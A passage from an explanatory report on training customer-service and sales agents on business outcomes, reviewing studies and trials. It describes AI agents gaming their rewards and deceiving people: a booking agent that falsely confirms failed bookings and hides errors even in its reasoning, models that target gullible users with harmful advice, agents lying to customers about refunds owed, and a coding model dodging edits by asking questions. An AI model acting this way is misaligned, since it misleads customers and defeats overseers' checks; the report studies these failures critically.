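The second test lasted eight days, with about 17,500 conversations for each agent. The new agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot, a gap of 17.5 points (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8). The share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, and experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the bot's. If the agent had closed more conversations mainly by misleading people or wearing them down, at least one of these measures should have worsened. But 48 hours is too short to catch a promise like the broadband agent's.

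### Simulated customers and successful employees

Simulation can supply an outcome for every reply within seconds. In the system of Gao and colleagues, also at Meituan, a language model plays a customer with a set personality and goal and gives a satisfaction score when the conversation ends. The researchers took the personalities from anonymised logs of real conversations. Their version of GRPO computes the advantage of turn $t$ in conversation $i$ as

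$$A_{i,t}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(R_{O,i}+R_{P,i,t}-\lambda\,\mathbb{I}(d_{i,t})\big)$$

where $R_{O,i}$ is the simulated customer's final satisfaction and $R_{P,i,t}$ is another model's score for how well the turn follows service principles. The indicator $\mathbb{I}(d_{i,t})$ is 1 if the agent's decision $d_{i,t}$ is a costly one, such as paying compensation, and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ adjusts during training to hold average spending to a budget, and Norm rescales the results using the mean and standard deviation of all the turns' rewards.

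The trained agent outperformed closed-source models and other training methods in a food-delivery scenario. But the simulated customer gives its score before any promised refund could arrive. If it scores a promised refund as highly as a paid one, the agent gets a higher reward for promising, because only paying incurs the penalty. Avoiding this depends on the turn-by-turn score detecting promises that the company won't keep.

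Outcomes can also determine which people an agent learns from. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes OlaMind, a customer-service model at ByteDance. The team collected conversations by employees with high resolution rates and five-star ratings. Another model extracted the reasoning and strategies behind their replies, and OlaMind first learned to reproduce these. Later reinforcement learning used scores from language-model judges and a set of criteria written for each case, but did not reward real resolutions.

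In the strongest version, the first stage of imitating successful employees raised the hallucination rate on the researchers' benchmark from 23.7% to 43.9%. The rate fell to 19.7% only after a later stage that penalised hallucinations directly. The T-Tech findings suggest that the model may have imitated the employees' confidence without access to everything they knew.

The live A/B test of OlaMind covered 65% of traffic in community support and livestreams over a full business cycle, with users split evenly at random. OlaMind raised issue resolution by an average of 23.67% and reduced transfers to humans by 6.6% compared with the existing model.

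### How common direct outcome training is

| System | Source of the training signal | Role of real people's behaviour | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AdLlama | Reward model trained on past clicks | Reward | 6.7% higher click rate in a live test |
| Call-quitting agent | Best quitting times, worked out from past sales | Target for imitation | 130 of 132 sales kept on recorded calls |
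| Fin Apex 1.0 and 2.0 | Reportedly resolution outcomes, probably through a learned model | Probably part of the reward, and a test for releases | 73.1% resolved (1.0), then 8.6% more confirmed resolutions (2.0) |
| CARE | Verified corrections of the agent's mistakes | Test for releases | Satisfaction from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4 to 1.7 above |
| T-Tech's referral agent | Claims that records and documents support | Test for choosing a version | 80.8% closed without a human, up from 63.3% |
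| Meituan's simulated-customer agent | Simulated satisfaction, turn scores and a spending penalty | Source of the simulated personalities | Better than other methods in a food-delivery scenario |
| OlaMind | Language-model judges and written criteria | Choice of employees to learn from, and a live test | Resolution up 23.67%, transfers down 6.6% |

Only AdLlama and the call-quitting agent clearly learned from recorded clicks or sales, and neither converses with customers. Of the five systems that do converse with customers, only Fin appears to include real outcomes in its reward, probably through a model that predicts them. Developers more often use outcomes to compare versions of an agent, as they did for Fin, CARE, T-Tech's agent and OlaMind. This puts less optimization pressure on the agent than training does.

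Seven published systems are too few to estimate how many companies train directly on outcomes, and they probably underrepresent the companies that do. Researchers who replaced outcomes with a more careful reward have a method worth publishing, while a vendor that profits from training on sales or resolutions has good reason to keep the details secret.

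## What happened when models were trained on users' reactions or business goals

Vendors publish little about how training directly on outcomes changes a customer-service agent. Researchers have run such training with language models playing the users, buyers or customers, and the software company Cursor has described training a coding model on its real users' reactions. The amount of deception this training caused varied widely, and much of the difference seems to come from what each training setup rewarded.

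### A booking agent that learned to hide errors

In the first demonstration, in 2024, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights), to please simulated users. In each round, the model held thousands of conversations, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and started the next round with the updated model. KTO doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits ratings from real users.

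This kind of selection can quickly make a rare behaviour common. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model writes 1,600 replies and the 100 with the best ratings become positive examples. If 16 replies hide a mistake and get the highest ratings, they make up 1% of all replies but 16% of the positive examples. In the experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the method explores only what the model happens to write.

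In the booking task, a user wants to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The model collects the details and calls a booking tool, which always returns an error. The user sees the model's messages but not the tool's response. Simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error.

Before training, the model almost always handled booking errors properly, for instance by admitting to a technical problem and offering to try again. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through. When one user wanted a table at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary the following month, the model said it had reserved one for 7:30 on the Friday, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, the model kept asking for details as if the tool had never responded, or questioned whether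 the user should go at all, given the weather in New York.

The couple would discover the lie when they arrived at the restaurant, weeks after Fin's 24-hour counting window or Zendesk's 72-hour window had ended. The user who stays home because of the weather may never discover a problem. Talking someone out of a booking creates no missing reservation to notice and probably no complaint, so a longer window would do little to catch it.

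The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had never done in training. In one case, a flight search for a trip to Bali failed. In its notes, the model planned to leave the error out of its reply because mentioning it would not be helpful and the user should feel confident about the trip. When it wrote out its reasoning, the model stopped inventing confirmations but still left out the errors. A developer reading these notes would see what looks like concern for the customer and no plan to deceive anyone.

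In three other tasks with the same training, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when a user wanted approval for it, to leave out the dangers of choices such as skipping medication, and to agree with extreme political views. The four tasks drew on about 128,000 opening situations, and no run used the same one twice, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. Some of the behaviour also carried over between tasks, as when a model trained only on the advice task consistently lied about bookings. Gemma-2 models with two, nine and 27 billion parameters developed the same problems, so a quirk of Llama is an unlikely explanation.

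### Two gullible users in a hundred

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll points out that every user in the booking task is vulnerable because none of them can check the tool's response at the time. People differ more in how they react to bad personal advice, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users in the therapy task gullible. These users approved when the model endorsed a harmful plan, while the rest approved of sensible advice. The model could distinguish the two groups using short notes on each user's character, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep.

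Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to give them harmful replies and to treat the other 98% properly. One test compared its replies to two nearly identical users, both a restaurant owner called Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes about him described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the model suggested exploring its causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

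The arithmetic already showed an incentive to target trusting customers, and this result shows that models can learn to do so through ordinary training. They learned the strategy about as well when 2% of users were gullible as when the proportion was much higher. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers' own summary, argues that the number of gullible users in the data probably matters more than their share. If so, a large vendor would have plenty of examples even if such users were rare. If 2% of Fin's two million weekly resolutions involved customers this trusting, the vendor would collect 40,000 examples a week.

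A model can learn to target gullible users from cues that don't describe gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of gullible and other users, the researchers replaced the character notes with hints about a favourite colour, red for gullible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the red group even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the researchers removed the notes and gave both kinds of user identical opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later reactions. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Imperfect targeting like this is easier to notice because it also harms other users.

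A support agent would have noisier cues than these, because the researchers built the two groups to differ and a real customer's trust depends on the day and the subject. Still, access to a customer's account history gives an agent much more information than a favourite colour does.

### Standard tests that noticed almost nothing

The researchers then gave the trained models two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Before training, the model scored 0.14 and 0.31 on the sycophancy tests and 0.12 on the toxicity test, with higher scores being worse on all three. After training on the booking task, its scores were the same. The model trained with 2% gullible users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, so it looked slightly better than the original.

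When every user in the therapy task was gullible, one sycophancy score rose to 0.21 and toxicity rose to 0.18. A careful team might have investigated these increases. Extra safety training, one of several remedies the researchers tried, lowered the scores below their starting point but left most of the harm in place.

The sycophancy tests consist of quiz questions and requests for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. They contain no failed bookings and no notes about trusting users, so they never set off the behaviour the models had learned in training. A vendor that reports unchanged scores on general safety tests therefore gives a deployer little information about how its agent handles a failed refund.

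### Sales pitches trained on simulated buyers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training for sales rather than users' approval. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to write pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. GPT-4o-mini played twenty buyers with different biographies, who commented on both pitches and chose one. El and Zou prompted the two models to stay truthful.

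The researchers tried two kinds of training. One made the pitch that most buyers preferred more likely. The other did this too, but also taught the model to predict the buyers' comments, so that it might learn which parts of a pitch had worked. Both reduce the quantity

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(m_y\mid a)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi_\theta(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2)\Big]$$

where $a$ is the product description, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two pitches, $m_y$ is the preferred one and $t_i$ is what buyer $i$ wrote about them. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives training on winning pitches alone, and setting it to 1 adds the comments. Nothing in the formula compares the pitch with the facts about the product.

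The researchers then compared each trained model head-to-head with its untrained version on 1,024 new products. If the two performed equally well, each would be chosen 50% of the time. GPT-4o judged whether each pitch misrepresented the product description, and human evaluators checked GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Model | Training | Gain in win rate | Pitches that misrepresent the product | Relative rise |
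|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Winning pitches | 6.26 points | 2.28% to 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 0.08 points | 0.91% to 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 0.52 points | 0.91% to 1.27% | 39.6% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different models. The version of Llama that gained 6.3 percentage points in sales showed a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the version with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in sales. The 14.0% is a relative change, equal to 0.32 percentage points. The word "sales" also overstates what was measured, which was a choice between two pitches with no money spent.

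Even the larger relative increases are based on few pitches. If GPT-4o judged one pitch per test product, Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is from about 23 pitches to 27, and Qwen's from 0.91% to 1.43% is from about 9 to 15. Assuming the two sets of pitches are independent, the differences are about half a standard error for Llama and one for Qwen, so chance could easily produce them. El and Zou ran the judge three times and got stable rates, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that another thousand products would give the same result.

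The result is also hard to read as a trade of honesty for sales. Even if the extra 0.32% of Llama's pitches that misrepresented a product had won every comparison instead of half, the win rate would have risen by only 0.16 points, out of a gain of nearly six. Almost all of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better style, more relevant details or exaggeration too mild for the judge to flag. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose the most in relative terms, yet buyers hardly preferred its new pitches. Its extra falsehoods look more like a side effect of the training than something the buyers rewarded. Training a model on pitches picked at random would help to separate these explanations.

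El and Zou also trained the models to write election messages and social-media posts, where some of the effects are much clearer. The share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, too large an increase to attribute to chance if the number of posts was similar. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Across the three kinds of writing, harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, which gives the general worry some support, although the evidence from sales is the weakest.

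The researchers tested one claim on people. They showed participants pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with comments, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 59%. Simulated buyers had preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%, which is good evidence that a vendor can train on simulated buyers to produce pitches that real people prefer. The judge detected no false claims in about 97% of the trained model's pitches, so the result isn't evidence that people fell for false claims.

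### Agents that know what the customer is owed

A false statement in a pitch may be a mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tries to rule this out with a benchmark, KnownLieBench. In each of its 112 cases, the agent receives a written policy, a customer's record and a request. Before the customer appears, the agent answers a neutral question about what that customer is entitled to. The deception score includes only cases where the customer is owed something and the agent correctly said so in its answer.

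The cases cover refunds from shops and airlines, rental deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health-insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. In 64 of them, the company owes the customer the remedy or has no right to the payment it wants. In the other 48, the company is right to refuse. These cases guard against a judge that counts every refusal as a lie. The agent talks to a customer played by GPT-4o-mini and finishes by taking an action, such as refunding a card or issuing store credit.

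In the main condition, a private note tells the agent about the company's interests. The shop's version says that cash refunds count against the agent's performance and that it should avoid giving one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note never mentions lying, but it is more than an incentive, because the agent can't follow it and also give the customer what the policy promises. The condition is more like a badly written instruction from a deployer than the indirect pressure of a bonus.

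Across 18 models, agents given the business note lied in about a quarter of the scored conversations. The reported rates were 2.1% or lower when the note only asked them to resolve the request accurately. Rates under the business note varied widely by model. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied once in nearly 200 conversations. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied in 36% to 39%, Llama-3.1-8B in 47% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52% to 54%, depending on how much the customer trusted the agent at the start. Model size explains little of this variation, since a "mini" model was among the most honest and a much larger one lied most often.

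The judge, GPT-5.1, had to support each accusation with an exact quotation. Its verdicts agreed 93% of the time with those of two people who independently labelled 60 conversations. Some agents invented a fee or deadline but also told the customer about the correct remedy. A stricter count, which includes only conversations in which the agent never disclosed that remedy, lowers the average rate for the 15 models with full records from 21.9% to 14.7%.

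The agents lied about equally often to customers who were initially trusting and initially suspicious, but their lies worked far more often on the trusting ones. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones. The benchmark's trusting customers check less by design, so a higher success rate with them was more or less built in. The design didn't determine how often the agents lied, though, so the similar rates suggest that these models don't target trusting customers without training that rewards them for it.

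### A business reward that did not increase lying

The KnownLieBench paper also trained models on business goals, in the experiment closest to customer service, and its main result is negative. The researchers collected conversations by Llama-3.1-8B and rewarded those that ended in the action the company preferred. In separate runs, they rewarded conversations in which the judge had found a lie, or those in which the customer got what the policy promised. They trained the model to imitate the best conversations in some runs, and used preference training or GRPO on new conversations in others. The table shows how often the model lied with the business note on held-out cases.

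| What the reward paid for | Method | Lying before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's preferred action | Imitation | 51% to 52% | −8 to +9 |
| The company's preferred action | Preference training | 51% to 50% | −8 to +8 |
| The company's preferred action | GRPO | 51% to 53% | −6 to +10 |
| A lie that the judge detected | Imitation | 47% to 52% | −4 to +13 |
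| A lie that the judge detected | Preference training | 47% to 55% | −1 to +15 |
| The remedy owed to the customer | Imitation | 51% to 40% | −18 to −3 |

None of the rewards for serving the company's interests, or even for lying itself, raised the rate by more than chance could explain. Rewarding the model for giving customers the remedy they were owed clearly lowered it. The rate moved in the same directions in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, rising from 21% to between 23% and 25% with business rewards, but there were too few conversations to draw a conclusion.

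This result appears to contradict the booking experiment because the two rewards depended on different things. The booking agent was rewarded according to the user's rating, so it had to affect what the user believed. In KnownLieBench, the agent chooses the final action itself, so it could earn the business reward by issuing store credit, whether or not the customer had accepted its reasons. A lie might make this go more smoothly, but the reward didn't require one. In the causal diagrams, a path from the agent's decision to the reward bypassed the customer's beliefs.

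The agents also differed before training. The booking agent was almost honest, so training could make it much worse. The KnownLieBench agent was already lying in half of its conversations because of the note in its prompt, and training rewarded it for pursuing a goal it had already been given.

The business training was also weak. Only 10% of the original conversations ended in the company's preferred action, against 49% that ended in the remedy owed to the customer, so training toward the owed remedy had about five times as many good examples to imitate. GRPO ran for only 50 steps with four conversations per case, and the average reward was around 20%. If each conversation earned either 1 or 0, the chance that all four in a group earned 0 was about 0.8⁴, or 41%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so it learned nothing from those cases. The researchers caution that other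 training might well produce an increase.

The experiment did not detect an effect, but its intervals are wide enough to include increases of eight to 15 points. El and Zou's largest rise in misrepresentation was about half a point, too small for this experiment to detect. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither gives a good estimate of how much a business reward increases lying in ordinary support work.

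After the model was trained to imitate conversations selected by the judge's lie labels, its lies in the neutral condition succeeded in about 77% of cases, up from 41%, a change that a count of lies would miss. This happened whether the researchers had selected for lying or for honesty, so the likely cause is something in the conversations rather than the goal of the reward. The estimate is rough, with an interval for the increase that runs from 11 to about 63 percentage points. The same model, GPT-5.1, also supplied the training labels and graded the result.

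### A coding model trained on live reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent that runs on its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains the model on what users do. Cursor deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become notably worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so the model can change several times a day.

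Cursor reported that the training worked. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are modest gains in things programmers plausibly want.

The training also exposed two faults in the reward. One was that Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to the tools it uses to read files and run commands. Ordinary attempts at difficult tasks often failed, and training made them less likely. Invalid calls were never penalized, so they became more likely on the tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

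The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so asking a clarifying question, which changed no code, risked no penalty. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with an edit fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend and adjusted the reward. AI Beat's *The Agent Learns to Dodge* (2026) remarks that, to users, the model had simply become cautious and annoying.

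The reward in the router example favoured a confident guess over a question, whereas Composer's reward favoured asking. Small details of the scoring rule can evidently determine whether an agent guesses too often or asks too many questions, and a team may not know which until it looks at live traffic.

Both of Composer's exploits shifted difficult work into cases where the reward could not register a failure, though neither deceived anyone about a fact. Customer service has many such cases. A vendor might exclude conversations from its training data if they are escalated or end with an unanswered question. An agent trained on the rest could learn to steer its hardest customers into the excluded kinds of conversation. Keeta's agent did something similar when preference training taught it to hand customers to a human immediately.

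Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about training on real people. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users who want to get something done will object, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is reasonable for programmers, who can run the code and usually respond within an hour. It is much less convincing for someone who has just received a false booking confirmation or let the agent talk her out of a trip. She gives a good rating that day, and the next update counts it as a success.

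### How far the results apply to customer service

| Experiment | Whose reactions or actions set the reward | Models | Amount of training | Who judged the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking and advice | Simulated users who rated replies | 2 to 27 billion parameters | Repeated rounds until ratings stopped rising | GPT-4o-mini, plus the known result of each booking |
| Sales pitches | Simulated buyers who chose a pitch | 8 billion parameters | One pass through the examples | GPT-4o, checked by people |
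| KnownLieBench training | The agent's own final action, or a judge's label | 8 and 27 billion parameters | Two passes, or 50 steps of GRPO | GPT-5.1, checked by people |
| Composer | Real users of a code editor | A commercial coding model | Continuous, with updates as often as every five hours | Cursor's own monitoring |

Builders of support agents should take the booking result most seriously, despite its artificial setting. The experiment's tool failed every time, whereas a real one might fail once in a hundred bookings, and real customers might look for a confirmation email before giving a rating, so the experiment can't predict how often a live agent would lie. But the result hardly depends on the judge, because the tool never booked anything and every claim of success was therefore false. The experiment's central condition, that customers react before they can check what the agent told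 them, is also common in customer service.

The model's size probably matters less than its starting behaviour. Larger models may be better at recognising who will believe them, but capable models scored at both ends of the range on KnownLieBench. Training can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so a vendor that starts from a model with a lying rate near zero has an advantage. That advantage can disappear within a few rounds of training, as it did for Williams and colleagues' agent, though that was a small model whose safety training dates from 2024. We don't yet know whether the same reward would increase lying as quickly in a model such as GPT-5.5.

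The quality of the judge matters most where the reported effect is small. A judge that wrongly flags one pitch in a hundred would obscure a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, but it would barely affect a comparison between 0% and 50%. Cursor's evidence is limited by the company's own monitoring, which caught the shift to clarifying questions by tracking how often Composer made edits. An exploit that kept edits in place and users content would have looked like an improvement, so Cursor could not have reported it.

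Unlike the Javo field trial, none of these experiments put a sales agent in front of real customers. Composer's users were real, but they were specialists who could test the work they were judging. The simulated buyers' tastes closely matched those of people, but those people spent no money and never had to use the product.

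## What a large field trial of a sales agent found

Javo is a sales agent that answers visitors' questions and recommends products on companies' websites. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo on 100 websites, including online shops, hotels and financial advisers, from May 1 to September 30, 2026. The trial randomly split 14.8 million visitors into four groups. About 2.6 million saw no agent, 5.6 million could chat with Javo, 5.7 million with an agent running on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2, and 0.9 million with the website's own staff.

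According to Tannenbaum's figures, Javo sold more than GPT-5.2 and about as much as the staff, without more returns or complaints. The customers were real and spent their own money. But Tannenbaum founded and runs the company that operates Javo, and some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile.

### How Javo learned to sell

Javo started as an existing language model. According to Tannenbaum, the company trained it on 4.6 million sales conversations, first by supervised learning, in which the model imitates recorded replies. The company then used preference training on 190,000 pairs of replies, chosen by whether the buyer moved forward. It used another 34,000 examples to teach the model the limits it must respect as a seller.

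Like Fin, Javo talks to customers and, judging by its preference pairs, seems to have learned partly from what customers did. The pairs don't distinguish useful information from pressure, so Javo had to learn restraint from the 34,000 limit examples.

### What the trial reported

Javo and GPT-5.2 had the same chat window, greeting, product data and rules, and both introduced themselves as AI. An independent sales trainer spent 14 hours writing extra sales instructions for GPT-5.2, as long as the company had spent tuning Javo's prompt.

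| Javo compared with | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion among all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversion among visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human staff | Conversion among visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

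Only about 8% of visitors wrote to the agent, whether it was Javo or GPT-5.2. The two models can be compared fairly on those visitors alone, because people sent their first message before either model had written anything. Comparing them with the staff is less fair. The staff worked on only 20 of the sites, and their chat window showed a first name instead of an AI notice. Only 5.8% of their visitors started a chat, so they may have talked to a different sort of customer. 11.26% of visitors bought something after chatting with Javo, and 11.20% did after chatting with the staff. Satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for the staff, though only about one in ten answered the survey. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with an employee.

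Javo's conversations also looked more like good selling. It asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for the staff. It resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for the staff. But the coding rule counts an objection as resolved when the agent cites catalogue evidence and the customer's later messages show less worry. Both can happen even when the evidence is selective.

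The trial would have counted as a failure if Javo had breached any guardrail metric, a measure that must not worsen while sales improve.

| Guardrail metric | Javo | Comparison | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent | Rise of 0.5 points |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent | Rise of 0.05 |
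| Agent's messages with an unsupported claim | 0.15% | 0.56% for GPT-5.2 | 1.0% |
| Agent's messages with a banned pressure tactic | 0.01% | 0.05% for GPT-5.2 | 0.1% |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 for GPT-5.2 | 0 |

The last three rows come from auditors who read 2,000 conversations by each agent without knowing which agent they were reading. Based on typical conversation length, each set contains about 8,000 messages by Javo or 6,000 by GPT-5.2. The percentages correspond to roughly 12 unsupported claims by Javo and 34 by GPT-5.2, which is a real difference. They also correspond to roughly one pressure tactic by Javo and three by GPT-5.2, which could easily be chance. At the same rate, Javo would make about 2,700 unsupported claims over all 452,000 of its chats.

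Sales training was therefore associated with fewer false statements, whereas El and Zou's simulated sales training produced slightly more. The 34,000 limit examples are an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

### The version without the limit examples

The company also built versions of Javo that lacked part of the training, but it tested them only on benchmarks, not with customers.

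The main sales benchmark was SalesLLM, which Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Sell More, Play Less*. The agent tries to sell consumer goods or financial services to a simulated customer in up to 20 rounds of conversation. Half of the score is the customer's intention to buy at the end, estimated by a classifier trained on 19,178 real marketing dialogues. The other half is a language model's rating of how far the sale progressed, based on whether the customer voiced a commitment, agreed to a next step, revealed facts such as a budget, and dropped any objections. The scores have a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings of the same dialogues.

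In the second test, the retail part of τ-bench, a simulated customer makes a request, such as an exchange or a refund, and the agent passes only if it carries out the right actions under a written store policy.

| Version | SalesLLM, out of 10 | τ-bench retail, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model before sales training | 5.73 | 65.0% |
| Supervised learning only | 6.51 | 70.0% |
| Javo without the limit examples | 7.13 | 58.0% |
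| Full Javo | 7.01 | 73.0% |
| Best general frontier model | 6.21 | 73.0% |

Without the limit examples, Javo sold slightly better but did much worse at following store policy, scoring below the model the company had started from. If the supervised-only version also lacked the limit examples, then learning from buyers' progress improved selling by 0.6 points and lowered the τ-bench score by 12 points.

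A team that chose its release by sales score would have picked this version. It also came first, with 0.81 to full Javo's 0.79, on *SmartSalesBench* (2026), a second sales benchmark that simulates resistant buyers. The team could not have detected the problem from the SalesLLM score, because both halves of that score depend on how the customer responds, and an agent that wins over a hesitant buyer with a discount the shop never approved gains on both.

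The retail part of τ-bench has only 115 tasks, so the fall from 65% to 58% could be due to chance, though a 15-point gap is less likely to be. A failed task may also mean that the agent mishandled a tool, so 58% isn't a measure of honesty. Nobody knows how this version would have affected revenue or complaints on a live website.

The interval for full Javo's sales score, 6.87 to 7.15, includes 7.13, so the limit examples may not have lowered the score at all. This comparison is therefore not enough evidence for a vendor to claim that restraint loses too many sales.

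The sales benchmark poorly predicted how Javo would compare with human staff. On SalesLLM, people with one to three years' experience scored 6.13, slightly further behind Javo than the best general model was. In the trial, Javo clearly beat the general model but only tied with the staff, who had a median of 25 months in the job. The scores from Su and colleagues' simulated customers may not fully reflect something that people do well, or the staff may have been talking to customers who were more willing to buy.

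### Numbers that don't fit together

The oddest result concerns GPT-5.2. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2's revenue relative to no agent was about

$$\frac{1.100}{1.169}\approx0.94$$

This implies that adding an agent based on GPT-5.2 reduced the websites' revenue by about 6%. Tannenbaum does not explain the drop or report a direct comparison between visitors who had the GPT-5.2 agent and those who had no agent, although the trial included both groups. The estimate is approximate because it combines two averages that may cover different sites. Treating the two results as independent gives a range of roughly −12% to +1%, so the drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 may also have talked some people out of purchases, as the honest agent in the computer shop did, and some of those people may have been better off. In a later paper, *ChatGPT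 Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant's reluctance to sell can be good for buyers, and acknowledges that the trial does not show why Javo sold more.

The 16.9% increase in revenue is surprisingly large. Visitors who never chatted had the same experience with either agent, so the whole difference must come from the 8% who did. The trial's planners assumed that 8% of those who chatted would buy, compared with 2.2% of all visitors, so chatters would place about 29% of all orders. If they bought 21.6% more often, total orders would rise by about 6%. To raise revenue by 16.9%, Javo's buyers would also have had to spend about 30% more per order. Tannenbaum forecast 1% to 4% for this figure. The plan promised to report the average order value among these buyers, but the results don't include it. A deployer would want to know whether the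 revenue figure is wrong or Javo was selling considerably more expensive things.

The comparison with human staff also departs from the trial's plan. Under the plan, Javo would count as no worse than the staff if the lower end of the interval stayed above −10%, but the results use a margin of −7%. The lower end is −5.0%, so Javo passes under either margin. A more serious problem is that the results include neither the planned adjustment for differences between people who chat with an AI and those who chat with a person, nor the planned comparison of all visitors.

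Other details suggest careless reporting, at the least. Tannenbaum estimated the revenue effect both for a typical site and as an average weighted by visitors, and got exactly the same estimate and interval. The Javo and GPT-5.2 groups differ in size by about 100,000 visitors. If each visitor had an equal chance of joining either group, luck would rarely produce a gap of more than 7,000. The company excluded some faulty sessions at two sites, which might account for the rest of the gap, but the paper doesn't give the number excluded.

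Tannenbaum claims no registration, so readers can't check the plan against an earlier public copy, although an appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan". Tannenbaum also claims no independent statistical review or outside ethics approval. Many of the websites came from the author's own network of clients and agencies.

The training data are uncertain too. Two weeks before the trial paper appeared, *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) counted 725,219 records in the main conversation table of Aiso, a related company, of which 41,800 carried a commercial label. The paper states that these figures don't verify a claim that millions of commercial conversations trained Javo, though a larger collection may exist elsewhere. Another audit, *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026), examined 67 purchase-related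 conversations from Aiso's database. The user wrote again about the same purchase in only 18 of them, and nobody reported buying anything or committed to buying it. If Javo's training conversations were similar, it would have been difficult to tell which replies had brought a buyer closer to a purchase. Conversations from shops' own websites might well show this more clearly.

Javo may still increase sales despite these problems. The trial's random assignment is a good design, and a 21.6% advantage over GPT-5.2 among people who chatted is plausible. But this evidence is too weak for a deployer to budget for 10% more revenue, and OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2.

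### Steering that the guardrails could miss

The return rate covers every order on the site, including those from people who never chatted, so bad chats have only a small effect on it. Suppose 1,000 orders without an agent become 1,080 with Javo, in line with the 8% rise in conversion. If customers returned the extra 80 at twice the usual rate, the overall rate would rise from 4.1% to 4.4%, still within the guardrail. The reported rate fell to 4.0%, which is evidence against this. But Tannenbaum submitted the paper 20 days after the trial ended, when customers could still return some September purchases and cancel winter hotel bookings.

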